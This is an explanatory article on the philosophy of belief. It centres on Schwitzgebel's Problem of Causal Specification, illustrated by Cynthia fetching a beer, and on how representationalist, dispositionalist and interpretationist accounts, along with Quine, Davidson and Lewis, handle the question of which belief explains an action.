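# Why one action fits countless beliefs: the underdetermination of belief content

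## What does it mean to explain an action by a belief?

We usually explain an action by naming something the person believed and something she wanted. But one action tends to fit many beliefs, some vague and some detailed. In the philosophy of mind, this problem is called the underdetermination of belief content. A woman who goes to the fridge for a beer may act on the belief that there is beer in the fridge, or on a belief about the brand and the shelf, and her walk across the kitchen looks the same either way. Philosophers disagree about whether one of these beliefs is the one she really acted on, and the disagreement bears on what beliefs are.

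"Belief" has a wider sense here than in everyday talk. In ordinary English, "I believe" often signals faith or doubt, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. Philosophers use the word for the attitude anyone has when she takes something to be true, however mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Most of the time, a person isn't thinking about most of her beliefs. A man who thinks plaid ties are hideous still believes this, in this sense, while he is asleep.

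### Belief and desire

Suppose someone takes an umbrella as she leaves the house because she thinks it is going to rain. This explanation satisfies us only because we assume other things about her that it leaves unstated. In *Belief, Desire, and Action*, Colin McGinn uses umbrellas to show that neither a belief nor a desire is enough by itself. A wish to stay dry will not lead anyone to pick up an umbrella unless she believes that umbrellas keep people dry, and that belief will not lead her to take one if she wants to get soaked. The full explanation therefore includes her belief about the weather, her belief about umbrellas, and her desire to stay dry.

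The most influential modern statement of this pattern is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He argued that anyone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" toward actions of some kind, such as a want, a sense of duty or a passing whim, and believes that what she is doing is an action of that kind. He called the pair the primary reason. People rarely state both halves. A sailor who says he is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing need not add that he wants to stop it.

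Davidson's other thesis was that the primary reason causes the action. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by the later Wittgenstein, thought that giving a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern, not by citing a cause. Davidson agreed about the pattern but argued that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, yet not do it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to vacuum early in the morning: she will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbor. She may act on only one of these reasons, but both fit what she does, so we cannot tell from fit alone which one it was. On Davidson's view, the "because" in "she did it because..." is causal, and the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to vacuum. If beliefs are causes, however,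 we can ask exactly which belief caused an action.

A false belief can still explain an action. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not been, so even by his own standards nothing justified the killing. Many philosophers now deny that Othello's *reason* was a mental state. They say his reason was her supposed infidelity, because he was thinking about Desdemona and hardly about his own beliefs. On most such accounts, however, a person must still believe or know something before it can move them to act, and we can still ask what precisely Othello believed.

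Davidson also noticed that actions are more detailed than wants. When someone turns on a light, she does it at a precise moment and in a particular way. Her want has no such detail, and any of indefinitely many flips of the switch would have satisfied it. He was writing about wants, but a similar difficulty arises for beliefs. Every detail of an action is fixed, but we can't tell from it how detailed the belief behind it was.

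### Content and specificity

The content of a belief is what the person believes. In English, we usually state it in a "that" clause, as in "she believes *that it will rain today*." On the standard view, the clause specifies a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* sets out this view and notes that Davidson and others have criticized it. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share a belief even if neither speaks the other's language. A candidate content for an action is one that would make sense of the action if the person believed it, given what she wanted.

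Contents stand in logical relations to one another. Suppose someone considers these two sentences at breakfast:

- It will rain this afternoon.
- It will rain today.

The belief that it will rain this afternoon *entails* the belief that it will rain today, because if the first is true, the second must be true as well. The reverse does not hold, since the rain might come only at night. The first belief is therefore more specific, meaning that it rules out more possibilities. For example, it rules out a dry afternoon followed by a wet evening, which the second belief leaves open.

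Robert Stalnaker defends an account along these lines, in which the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) where the belief is true. Content A is more specific than content B when every world in A is also in B but some worlds in B are not in A. This account has trouble with mathematics. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" would have the same content, and anyone who believed one would believe the other. Stalnaker replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, but few philosophers have agreed. The idea of ruling out possibilities still works well enough for beliefs about rain and beer.

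Some chains of entailment have no end. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Contents also don't always line up on one scale from vague to precise. "It will rain hard today" and "it will rain this afternoon" both entail "it will rain today", but neither entails the other. A light afternoon shower would make only the second true, and a downpour at midnight would make only the first true. A person who likes to stay dry and expects to be out all day would go back for her umbrella if she held either belief.

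### A belief and the words that report it

A belief attribution is a statement that someone believes something, usually worded by someone other than the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* introduces the question of how much the wording matters through a puzzle that the German logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892, retold with characters from the Superman comics. Lois Lane admires Superman and works alongside Clark Kent, but she does not realize that they are the same man. "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is true, but "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" seems false, although both names refer to the same person. The choice of name seems to convey how Lois thinks of the man as well as which man she is thinking of.

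In other reports, the words don't convey how the believer thinks of the person the belief is about. Jane can point at Clark Kent and truly say, "Lois believes that he is strong", and nobody takes "he" to capture how Lois thinks of him. If Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics", the "I" expresses his point of view, not Alice's. And "many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics" can be true even if those people each think of Smith differently.

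The speaker also partly decides how detailed a belief report is. A neighbor might say of the woman with the umbrella, "She thinks it's going to rain," while her husband, who has seen the forecast, says, "She thinks the storm will get here by four." Both may be right. We can't conclude that she has two beliefs just because both sentences are acceptable, and the fact that one of them comes naturally to us is weak evidence that it gives the exact content of her belief.

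### Content and carrier

A representation, in this literature, is an inner state or structure that has content and that a thinker can use in thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* defines it more broadly as a mental object with semantic properties, such as referring to something or being true under certain conditions. Either way, what a representation is about is distinct from the physical or computational structure that carries its content, which philosophers often call the vehicle. For example, a weather forecast can have the same content whether it is printed on paper or read aloud on the radio.

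Fred Dretske thought that something represents a feature of the world when it has the function of tracking that feature. One of his examples is marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line up with the Earth's field like compass needles. North of the equator the field slopes downward as it runs north, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. The magnets are the carrier, and the content, on this description, is the direction of the oxygen-poor water. The magnets turn the bacterium by ordinary physics, and we bring in the content when we say what the magnets are for. Dretske did not conclude that bacteria have beliefs, which he thought required a whole collection of such systems, working together and shaped in part by learning.

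Contents and carriers need not match one to one. Some cognitive scientists think that memory consists of separate fragments, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that on such models one person may have several copies of the same belief. Closely related contents can also have unrelated carriers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes an imaginary organism with two detectors. One enters state alpha when P is true, and the other enters state beta when P and Q are both true. What beta represents entails what alpha represents, yet the two states could be structurally unrelated. Many philosophers doubt that human minds work like this, because people who can think one thought can normally recombine its parts into others, which suggests that representations share parts. Still, "it will rain this afternoon" entails "it will rain today", and we cannot tell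 from that entailment alone whether someone who believes both has two inner structures, one, or none that corresponds neatly to either.

### Three accounts of believing

Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have a representation with the right content in the right causal role. In one common version, the representation sits in memory until it becomes relevant. For example, a man reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and does not think about it for days. When a video about molluscs comes on, he retrieves the fact and tells his daughter. Jerry Fodor thought that such representations are sentences in an inner "language of thought"; other representationalists compare them to maps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view.

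Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to have the dispositions to act, feel and reason that are typical of someone who believes it. A person who believes that it will rain tends to take an umbrella, say "yes" if asked whether it will rain, feel surprised by a clear sky, and conclude that the picnic is off. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), defends a version that includes dispositions to private feelings and inferences as well as to outward behavior. He compares believing to having a personality trait, which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree. Dispositionalists can accept that believers have internal representations, but they do not define belief by them.

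Interpretationism is the view that to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it, given one's whole pattern of behavior. Its two best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett starts with how we predict what people do. Suppose a woman boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. A physicist's description of her movements would miss what these actions have in common, which is that they all make sense if she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Dennett, to have the belief is to fit such a pattern. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets someone with a wholly unfamiliar language and has to work out what she means, believes and wants from what she says and does. On his view, a believer is a being that such an interpreter could in principle understand.

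Members of all three camps can also be functionalists, who hold that a state counts as a belief because of its typical causes and effects. They can therefore agree on much of what beliefs do while disagreeing about whether something with matching content must be stored inside the believer.

### Missing evidence and missing facts

Underdetermination arises when the evidence fits several answers, even though one of them may be true. Suppose we know only that a shopper spent exactly ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. She may have bought four oranges and two apples, or one orange and eight apples, but not six oranges. We cannot work out from the total which combination she bought, but she did buy a particular one, and a receipt would show which. Reasons for action can be like this. In an example of Davidson's, James goes to church to please his mother. We do not yet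 know whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty, though James himself may know.

Indeterminacy differs in that there is no fact about which of several answers is true. Schwitzgebel describes gradually forgetting the last name of his college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it easily. Later he could only have picked it out from similar names, then less and less reliably, until he forgot it entirely. He holds that there was no particular day on which he stopped believing that the name was, say, Guericke. If he is right, even a perfect record of his memory over those years would not reveal one. A representationalist who thinks that a name is either stored or not has some reason to disagree. Dennett and Davidson go further. They hold that two incompatible interpretations of a person may sometimes be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

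Most of the beliefs that fit a woman's trip back for her umbrella are compatible, so she may hold many of them at once. We want to know which of them she acted on, and at what level of detail. The dispute over belief content is about whether this is a case of underdetermination or of indeterminacy. If a representation with one definite content sent her back, her action underdetermines that content, and we should ask what other evidence could identify it. If nothing about her settles which content she acted on, the content is indeterminate, and any theory of belief that requires a definite one is in trouble.

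## Why does one trip to the fridge fit so many beliefs?

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, argues that representationalists cannot sensibly say which stored representation caused an action when many would fit it. He calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. The paper circulated as a draft for three years before appearing in April 2026 in *The Nature of Belief*, an Oxford collection he edited with the psychologist Jonathan Lewis-Jong.

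### Cynthia and her beer

Schwitzgebel posted the central passage on his blog as *New Paper in Draft* (2023). A woman named Cynthia is sitting on the couch when she suddenly wants a beer, and she gets up to fetch one. He lists eleven things she might believe that would explain this, including:

- There's beer in the fridge.
- There's beer on the bottom shelf of the refrigerator door.
- There's beer in the usual spot in the kitchen.
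- There are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge.

In another of these beliefs, Cynthia identifies the brand only by the picture puzzles in its bottle caps and her memories of drinking it illicitly in high school. The longest belief is tentative about the shelf, the brand and the container, and includes the small chance that her roommate finished the beer that afternoon.

Given that Cynthia wants a beer, any of these beliefs would make sense of her getting up. They are compatible, and Schwitzgebel thinks it plausible that she believes them all. She would agree to any of them if asked, apparently without working anything out. He thinks she already believed them two minutes earlier, before she wanted a beer.

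Cynthia could not confirm this by looking inward. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, a chapter written for the same collection, compares the difficulty to checking a refrigerator light, which is on every time we open the door. A belief comes to mind whenever we look for it, so introspection gives us no evidence about whether it was there before. Mendelovici thinks the case for such beliefs has to rest on something other than introspection, though she doesn't think we are under an illusion about them. She also points out that we can be conscious of having a belief without knowing its exact content. So even if we asked Cynthia, we might not find out which belief she acted on.

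### The four theses

The list is a problem only for a particular view of how beliefs cause actions. Schwitzgebel finds this view in the work of Jerry Fodor, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, and calls it industrial-strength representationalism. He divided it into four theses in a blog post, *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (2019), and revised them slightly in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025). "P" stands for any content, such as "there's beer in the fridge".

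- Presence: to believe that P, a person normally needs a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
- Discreteness: such a representation is normally either there or not there.
- Kinematics: rational actions come about when beliefs and desires interact causally, and they interact as they do because of their particular contents.
- Specificity: a rational action results from retrieving certain beliefs and desires in particular, as opposed to others closely related to them.

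The word "normally" in Presence leaves room for tacit beliefs, which a person does not store but can quickly derive from what she does store. Discreteness rules out partly present representations, except briefly or in rare cases. In the 2025 version of Kinematics, Schwitzgebel allows that the mind may respond to some structural feature of a representation that goes along with its content, rather than to the content itself. Similarly, a vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, which go along with its value.

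The Specificity thesis creates the problem for representationalists. Without it, they could say that Cynthia's beliefs about the beer got her off the couch as a loose group, and that there is nothing more exact to say.

Cynthia believes everything on the list, so by Presence she has a representation for each item. By Kinematics, one or more of these interacted with her desire for a beer and caused her to stand up. By Specificity, she retrieved those representations and not their near neighbors. Discreteness applies to parts of the mind as well as to the whole, so if retrieving a representation means bringing it into some part, such as working memory, each one either got there or did not. There must then be a fact about exactly which ones she retrieved. Even the eleven on the list allow 2<sup>11</sup> − 1 = 2,047 answers, since she could have retrieved any one of them or several together.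 Schwitzgebel says she might have retrieved exactly one, or two, or 37, or 814,406. The same question applies to her background beliefs, such as that the fridge is in the kitchen and that the floor is safe to walk on, and to her desires.

At least one prominent representationalist recognizes the four-thesis view as his own, though the evidence is an informal blog comment. Commenting on the 2019 post, Mandelbaum called it a fair and charitable account of his position, with some quibbles about Kinematics and Specificity. For example, he wasn't committed to the existence of desires, because he thought beliefs might drive action by themselves. Removing desires doesn't help with Cynthia, because we can still ask which beliefs she retrieved.

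### Counting the contents

Schwitzgebel estimates that there are at least a billion candidate contents. He imagines nine independent parameters with ten possible values each, which gives 10<sup>9</sup> combinations. In 2025 he named six of the parameters: location, price, brand, number, duration and container type.

Schwitzgebel wants to say that Cynthia believes all of the billion contents, so the values for each parameter have to be compatible. If the values for number were "exactly one bottle", "exactly two bottles" and so on, and the values for brand were ten different brands that might fill the shelf, any two of the contents would contradict each other, and she could consistently believe only one. The simplest way to make the values compatible is to treat them as degrees of precision. For location, they might run from "in the kitchen" through "in the fridge" and "in the fridge door"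 to "on the bottom shelf of the fridge door", with further steps to make ten. The most precise content on all nine parameters entails every other, so someone who believes it can believe the rest without contradiction.

We can also start from a single full description and make it vaguer. This time, let the ten values of each parameter exclude one another, and suppose that Cynthia has one definite value in mind for each. "Lucky Lager" becomes less specific if we widen it to "Lucky Lager or Pabst Blue Ribbon", and less specific again if we add a third brand. Each widened value is a set that includes the original one. The other nine values can each be in the set or out of it, so there are 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible sets for each parameter (counting the one we started with). For nine parameters, the total is

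512<sup>9</sup> = 2<sup>81</sup> ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

The full description entails all of these contents, but many of them would not explain Cynthia's trip. If we widen the location to all ten places, for instance, she has no reason to try the fridge first. Suppose four of the ten places are inside the fridge, and we allow only locations within those four. This leaves 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 sets for location instead of 512, and the total falls to 2<sup>75</sup>, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

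Neither total includes contents that link one parameter to another, such as "there's either Lucky Lager in the door or Pabst on the main shelf". To include them, we can use Stalnaker's idea that a content is a set of possibilities and treat each of the 10<sup>9</sup> full descriptions as one possibility. The right description then entails every set that includes it. There are 2<sup>999,999,999</sup> such sets, a number with about 301 million digits.

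The Problem of Causal Specification does not depend on any of these figures. The parameters aren't really independent, since the brand largely determines the price, but we can ask which representation Cynthia retrieved even if there are only two candidates. The size of the number matters more for Presence. Schwitzgebel notes that if Cynthia stored even one percent of a billion contents, she would have ten million representations for one minor set of facts. A representationalist has to say that she stores only a few of them and believes the rest in some other way. This leaves fewer candidates, but the problem of specification remains if she stores at least two that fit.

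### World War I and the brain-o-scope

Schwitzgebel thinks most people will see the Problem of Causal Specification as a pseudo-problem, and he compares it to asking for the cause of World War I. A historian might point to the assassination in Sarajevo, the system of alliances or the plans for mobilization, and each may be a good explanation for some purpose. Nobody expects one sentence, however long, to give the single correct cause. Schwitzgebel thinks we can likewise describe Cynthia's belief about the beer in many reasonable ways, some more apt than others, and that none of them is the only correct account of what moved her.

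This comparison will not persuade someone who thinks that beliefs are separate items in the mind. Historians who deny that the war had one exact cause still think there is a fact about which telegrams the Kaiser had read by a given evening. For Fodor, stored beliefs are rather like telegrams, and it makes sense to ask which ones Cynthia had "read" when she stood up, however many other conditions had to be in place. A reader called "Philosopher Eric" made a related point under the 2023 post, suggesting that a complex set of causes in the brain might represent a belief, just as the war had a complex set of causes. Schwitzgebel does not deny that something in Cynthia's head explains what she did. He told another reader in 2019 that he is a full realist about neurons and doubts only a middle level of representations with contents like "there's beer in the fridge".

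His other illustration is an imaginary device, the brain-o-scope, that can detect which representations are active. Suppose someone says that Cynthia is going to the fridge because she believes there is beer in it, and a scientist with a brain-o-scope replies that this is wrong, because the belief that moved her was that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Schwitzgebel finds this correction absurd. He finds it just as absurd that, without a brain-o-scope, we could explain her trip properly only by one-in-a-billion luck. He thinks industrial-strength representationalists are committed to both absurdities.

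### Vague reports can be true

Philosopher Eric objected that the scientist should refine the explanation instead of rejecting it, by saying that it is right and adding that the beer is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Schwitzgebel replied that the absurd correction seems to follow from the four theses, and that if it does not, he would like to hear why.

One answer is that a report can be true even though it leaves out detail. If a shopper bought four oranges and two apples, it is true that she bought fruit. Causal explanations often work the same way. If a window broke because a stone hit it, that explanation is still true after we learn that the stone was an egg-sized piece of granite. Similarly, it can be true that Cynthia went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it, even if the representation she retrieved was about Lucky Lager in the door.

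The philosopher Delia Graff Fara made a parallel point about desire in "Specifying Desires" (2013). It can be true that a woman wants to catch a fish even though a poisoned minnow would not satisfy her, because she wants a fish she can make a meal of. Similarly, "Cynthia wants a beer" is true even though she presumably doesn't want a warm, flat one.

This defense works only when the report is less specific than the belief. If Cynthia retrieved only "there's beer in the fridge", then anyone who says she acted on a belief about Lucky Lager in the door has said too much, and the scientist can fairly correct them. But a report can also be too vague to explain anything. "There's something in the fridge" follows from what Cynthia believes, but we would not cite it to explain why she went there for a beer.

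Even so, the defense largely answers the complaint about luck. Suppose that, in the version of the count with ten degrees of precision for each of nine parameters, Cynthia retrieved a representation at the fifth degree on all of them. Its content entails every content that is no more precise than it is on any parameter, and there are 5<sup>9</sup> = 1,953,125 of those, including itself. Someone who picked one of the billion at random would say something true about once in 512 tries. People do much better in practice because they don't pick at random. Someone who knows little about Cynthia's fridge, for example, will just say that she thinks there's beer in it.

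A representationalist who takes this position has to weaken Presence. As Schwitzgebel states it, believing that there is beer in the fridge normally requires a representation with exactly that content. If a belief affects action only through its own representation, and Cynthia retrieved only the one about Lucky Lager in the door, then it is false that she got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge. So Schwitzgebel is right that the absurd correction follows from the theses as he states them. But we can avoid it if we make a small change and allow that someone can believe there is beer in the fridge, and act on that belief, by having a representation with more specific content.

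This change does not settle which representation Cynthia retrieved. If Kinematics and Specificity are true, the brain-o-scope would still show a definite result, but everyday explanations of her trip no longer depend on that result. A representationalist can then treat her case as ordinary underdetermination, where there is a fact we lack the evidence to identify, as when we have not seen a shopper's receipt. Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a fact about which representation she retrieved. The oddness of the scientist's correction does not support his doubt, because we would find the correction odd even if Cynthia had retrieved exactly one representation.

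### What a representationalist can give up

In the 2019 discussion, Mandelbaum preferred to keep all four theses. On this view, there is a fact about what Cynthia retrieved, even if nobody ever discovers it. Schwitzgebel thinks this is risky, because several recent approaches in cognitive science, including some work on visual memory, do without representations that match the contents we ordinarily attribute to people. Mandelbaum replied that the language of thought is making a comeback. He mentioned a dissertation in which Nic Porot finds evidence of it in many animals, even insects, and statistical models of thinking that use a probabilistic version of it. Such evidence may show that minds contain sentence-like representations, but not how detailed Cynthia's representation of the beer is.

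Most of the other replies give up Presence in its strict form, including the defense that vague reports can be true and the view that Cynthia stores a few core beliefs and derives the rest when she needs them. Both keep Specificity for whatever she does store. In the same discussion, the philosopher Devin Curry suggested another reply, which distinguishes beliefs in the everyday sense from the inner states that psychologists posit. Cynthia's everyday belief that there is beer in the fridge would then be a real pattern in how she acts and reacts, and the inner states behind it might not match it one to one. Both Schwitzgebel and Mandelbaum were sympathetic. Curry's proposal drops Presence as a requirement on everyday beliefs and makes the Problem of Causal Specification a question for psychologists about inner states.

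Someone might also reply that Cynthia does have a representation, but one whose content is unlike anything on Schwitzgebel's list. One reader, drawing on a paper by Paul Cisek, suggested something closer to "given a desire for beer, walking to the fridge would be a good thing to do". This gives up both Presence and Kinematics as stated, because what moves Cynthia no longer has the content "there's beer in the fridge". Schwitzgebel objects that it is then unclear why citing her belief explains what she did. He adds that the reply would be a particular problem for Mandelbaum, who explains implicit bias by saying that people hold contradictory beliefs. That explanation seems to require one representation with the content P and another with the content not-P.

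A representationalist could give up Specificity by packing everything Cynthia believes about the fridge into one complex representation, perhaps something like a map. There would then be no neighboring representations to choose between. Schwitzgebel thinks this undermines Presence as well, and that the problem returns once we ask which part of the map she used. Giving up Discreteness alone helps less. If many representations were each partly active when she stood up, we could not say exactly how many she retrieved, but there might still be a fact about how active each one was.

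Two other chapters from the collection start from different views of what a belief is. *Lack of Attitude* (2026) rejects both representationalism and dispositionalism, and treats belief attributions as useful models of a person's unconscious dispositions. If this is right, we can model Cynthia in more or less detail, as an engineer can model a bridge, and Presence has no role. Mendelovici keeps the requirement that a belief represent its content. But she thinks when a belief's content goes beyond what is conscious, the believer gives it that content by ascribing it to herself, so the content need not come from a separate stored item. This may not pick out one belief in Cynthia's case, since she would readily ascribe any of the eleven to herself.

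Schwitzgebel's own dispositionalism is compatible with all four theses. He accepts that a mind could turn out to work just as Fodor described, but he would not define belief that way.

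## Would watching more behaviour single out one belief?

Cynthia's walk to the fridge is only one piece of evidence. We could collect much more by rearranging the fridge, asking her questions, and watching her face when she opens the door. If these tests ruled out every possible belief but one, we would know which belief she had acted on.

### Testing Cynthia

Suppose her roommate secretly moves the Lucky Lager from the door to the main shelf. Cynthia opens the fridge, reaches for the door, finds nothing there and starts looking around. We learn that she believed the beer was in the door, not just somewhere in the fridge. On another day, the roommate swaps the Lucky Lager for a different cheap brand. If Cynthia frowns at the label, she was expecting Lucky Lager. If she opens the bottle without pausing, perhaps she had no belief about the brand, though she may have had one and not cared.

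A person's frown at finding no beer in the fridge matters as much as her reaching for one. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Schwitzgebel includes such surprise among the dispositions of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. But a person can be surprised about something she wasn't thinking of. Someone who stumbles because a staircase has one step fewer than usual probably wasn't thinking about the number of steps as she walked down.

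Asking her helps less, since she would agree to everything on Schwitzgebel's list. She would also say yes if asked whether the fridge held fewer than forty bottles, but she may never have considered this, and our question may have prompted the belief.

These tests rule out some contents. If Cynthia would be no more surprised by two bottles than by four, we can drop "there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge". But we can only drop contents she doesn't believe. If she passes every test for "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge door", she will also pass the tests for "there's beer in the fridge door" and "there's beer in the fridge", which obviously follow from it. So the tests leave us with a family of compatible beliefs.

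This leaves the first trip unexplained, because two different versions of Cynthia could have made it. One retrieves only "there's beer in the fridge" while on the couch, and remembers the shelf and the brand when she opens the fridge. The other retrieves "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge door" before she stands up. Both walk to the kitchen, reach for the door, frown at the wrong label and say yes to our questions. Suppose we tell Cynthia, while she is still on the couch, that her roommate has moved the beer to the main shelf, and she goes anyway. This doesn't show that her belief about the door played no part in the earlier trip, because the second Cynthia would update her belief about the shelf and go too.

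Describing the trip in more detail doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains his view that a single action has many correct descriptions. In one movement, a man flips a switch, turns on a light and alerts a prowler outside, but he doesn't alert the prowler intentionally, because he doesn't know anyone is there. Cynthia's walk is likewise a trip to the fridge, a trip for a beer and a trip for a Lucky Lager. We could conclude that she had a belief about Lucky Lager if we knew that she was intentionally going for one, but to know that, we would already have to know what she had in mind.

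### How a desire can make up for a belief

So far we have assumed that we know what Cynthia wants. In 1957, Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, and Peter Geach, in *Mental Acts*, both argued against behaviorism, the view that to have a belief is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. They argued that a belief alone doesn't dispose a person to any particular behavior, because what she does also depends on what she wants, as McGinn's umbrella example shows. A behaviorist therefore has to mention desires when she defines a belief, and beliefs when she defines a desire.

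Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that this circularity can be avoided. Functionalists avoid it by defining all the mental states in a theory together. They say, roughly, that some states are related to one another and to perception and behavior in specified ways, and that belief and desire are the states that have those relations. Schlosser thinks a behaviorist can do the same if she may refer to whatever physical states underlie a person's dispositions. This removes the circularity from the definitions, but it does not guarantee that only one combination of belief and desire will fit what a particular person does.

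A stronger desire can offset a weaker belief. Suppose Cynthia goes to the kitchen whenever her confidence that she'll find a beer, multiplied by the value she places on having one, exceeds the effort of the walk. If she is 90 percent confident and values a beer at 2 units, the product is 1.8. If she is only 30 percent confident but values a beer at 6 units, it is also 1.8. If we kept making the walk longer, she would give up at the same point in both cases.

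To separate these two cases, we can put a bottle in front of her and use the effort she makes for it to estimate how much she values a beer. This assumes that she is certain the bottle contains beer, and that she wants it as much as the one in the fridge. If she suspects that we have refilled it with water, we will underestimate how much she wants a beer and overestimate how confident she was about the fridge.

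### If we had all the evidence

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine argued that even complete evidence about behavior would leave more than one good interpretation. He imagined a linguist translating a language that no outsider has studied before. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached rabbit parts, and pointing at one is also pointing at the other. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would have to translate the speaker's word for "same", and she might equally well translate it as "part of the same animal as". With enough adjustments of this kind, Quine thought, translators could produce incompatible manuals that all fit everything the speakers say or would say. He held that there would be no further fact about which manual was correct. The Internet Encyclopedia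 of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* extends this conclusion to beliefs, which on this view have no unique correct interpretation either.

A possible world contains a rabbit exactly when it contains undetached rabbit parts. On Stalnaker's account, "there's a rabbit" and "there are undetached rabbit parts" therefore have the same content, and the speaker has one belief that the linguist can report in two ways. Quine's example gives us rival beliefs only if contents are more finely divided than that. By contrast, "there's beer in the fridge" and "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge door" differ in content even on Stalnaker's account, because if the fridge held only a Pabst on the main shelf, the first would be true and the second false. They are still not rivals, since Cynthia can believe both.

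Davidson's argument starts with the connection between what people believe and what they mean. Suppose we ask Cynthia what is in the fridge and she says "lager", but the bottles contain pale ale. She may be wrong about the bottles, or she may use "lager" for any pale beer. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson held that his imagined interpreter faces this problem from the start, because she has no detailed knowledge of the speaker's beliefs.

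Ellis explains in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson took his method from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had faced a similar problem with belief and desire. The interpreter holds one factor, belief, fixed while she solves for the other, meaning. She first assumes that the speaker mostly agrees with her about what is going on around them, and assigns meanings on that basis. Where this would make the speaker look unreasonable, she attributes a mistaken belief. But she often has a choice. She can say that Cynthia is wrong about the beer, or give "lager" an unusual meaning and adjust her interpretation of Cynthia's other remarks to match.

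Davidson thought that when two such interpretations do equally well, each captures all there is to capture, so there is no fact about which is right. He also suggested that the propositions we use to report beliefs may be "overdesigned" for the job, meaning that beliefs may not be as finely divided as the sentences that report them. This would be a reason to doubt that there is a fact about whether Cynthia acted on a belief about beer or one about Lucky Lager.

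Fodor thinks beliefs are sentences stored in the head, so he would not accept this step. He could agree that two interpretations fit all of Cynthia's behavior and still say that only one matches what she has stored. Davidson's conclusion follows only if there is nothing more to her beliefs than an ideally informed interpreter could discover. Ellis argues that Davidson assumes this without independent support, though Ellis does not claim that it is false. Davidson once held that we interpret in this way whenever we understand anyone's speech, but he later abandoned that view.

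### Lewis's constraints

David Lewis thought that an interpreter with more facts and stricter rules could rule out most of the alternatives. In *Radical interpretation* (1974), he imagined that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. We know about the particles that make up Karl's body, his whole physical history, and how he would have been affected if things had gone differently, so we can use what goes on in his brain as well as what he does.

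Lewis's rules require that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his behavior and that they be reasonable for him to have. As far as possible, we should interpret him as believing what we would believe if we had his evidence, and as wanting what we would want if we had lived his life. Suppose someone says that Cynthia went to the fridge because she wanted to drink ketchup and believed that the beer bottles were full of it. This explanation makes sense of her walk, but nothing in her past would lead her to that belief or desire, so Lewis's interpreter rejects it.

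The requirement that beliefs and desires make sense of behavior is weak unless we also require them to be reasonable, as Lewis showed in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). Suppose Cynthia has the same evidence and does the same things in two possible worlds, which differ in some distant place she will never see. We can give each world the probability and value that our account of her mind assigned to the other. An option's expected value is the sum of probability times value over all the worlds where she takes it, so the swap only reorders the terms and leaves every option's expected value unchanged. With enough of these swaps, we can give Cynthia bizarre beliefs about the unseen parts of the universe, along with bizarre desires that cancel them out, and still fit everything she does.

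Lewis proposed that some contents are better candidates than others because they involve more natural properties, meaning properties that mark real similarities between things. "There's beer in the fridge" is a better candidate than "there's beer in the fridge if it is before 2030, and motor oil otherwise". Both fit anything Cynthia does before 2030 equally well, but the second groups very different situations together.

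These constraints eliminate strange interpretations, but the contents on Schwitzgebel's list are ordinary. Cynthia has good evidence for all of them, and people commonly have beliefs about brands of lager and fridge shelves. Even if "beer" were a slightly more natural category than "Lucky Lager", that would hardly show that she has no belief about Lucky Lager. A good interpretation would attribute both beliefs to her.

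Lewis widened the evidence again in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he wrote that he had posed the problem too individualistically and that we should also consider others of Karl's kind. If a certain brain state usually makes people expect rain, for example, we have some reason to interpret it that way in Karl, even if it has an unusual effect on him. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* defends Lewis's theory and blames many standard objections on misunderstandings of it. None of this bears directly on how specific a belief is, however, because most people who keep beer in the fridge have both vague and detailed beliefs about it.

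### Different probabilities, same preferences

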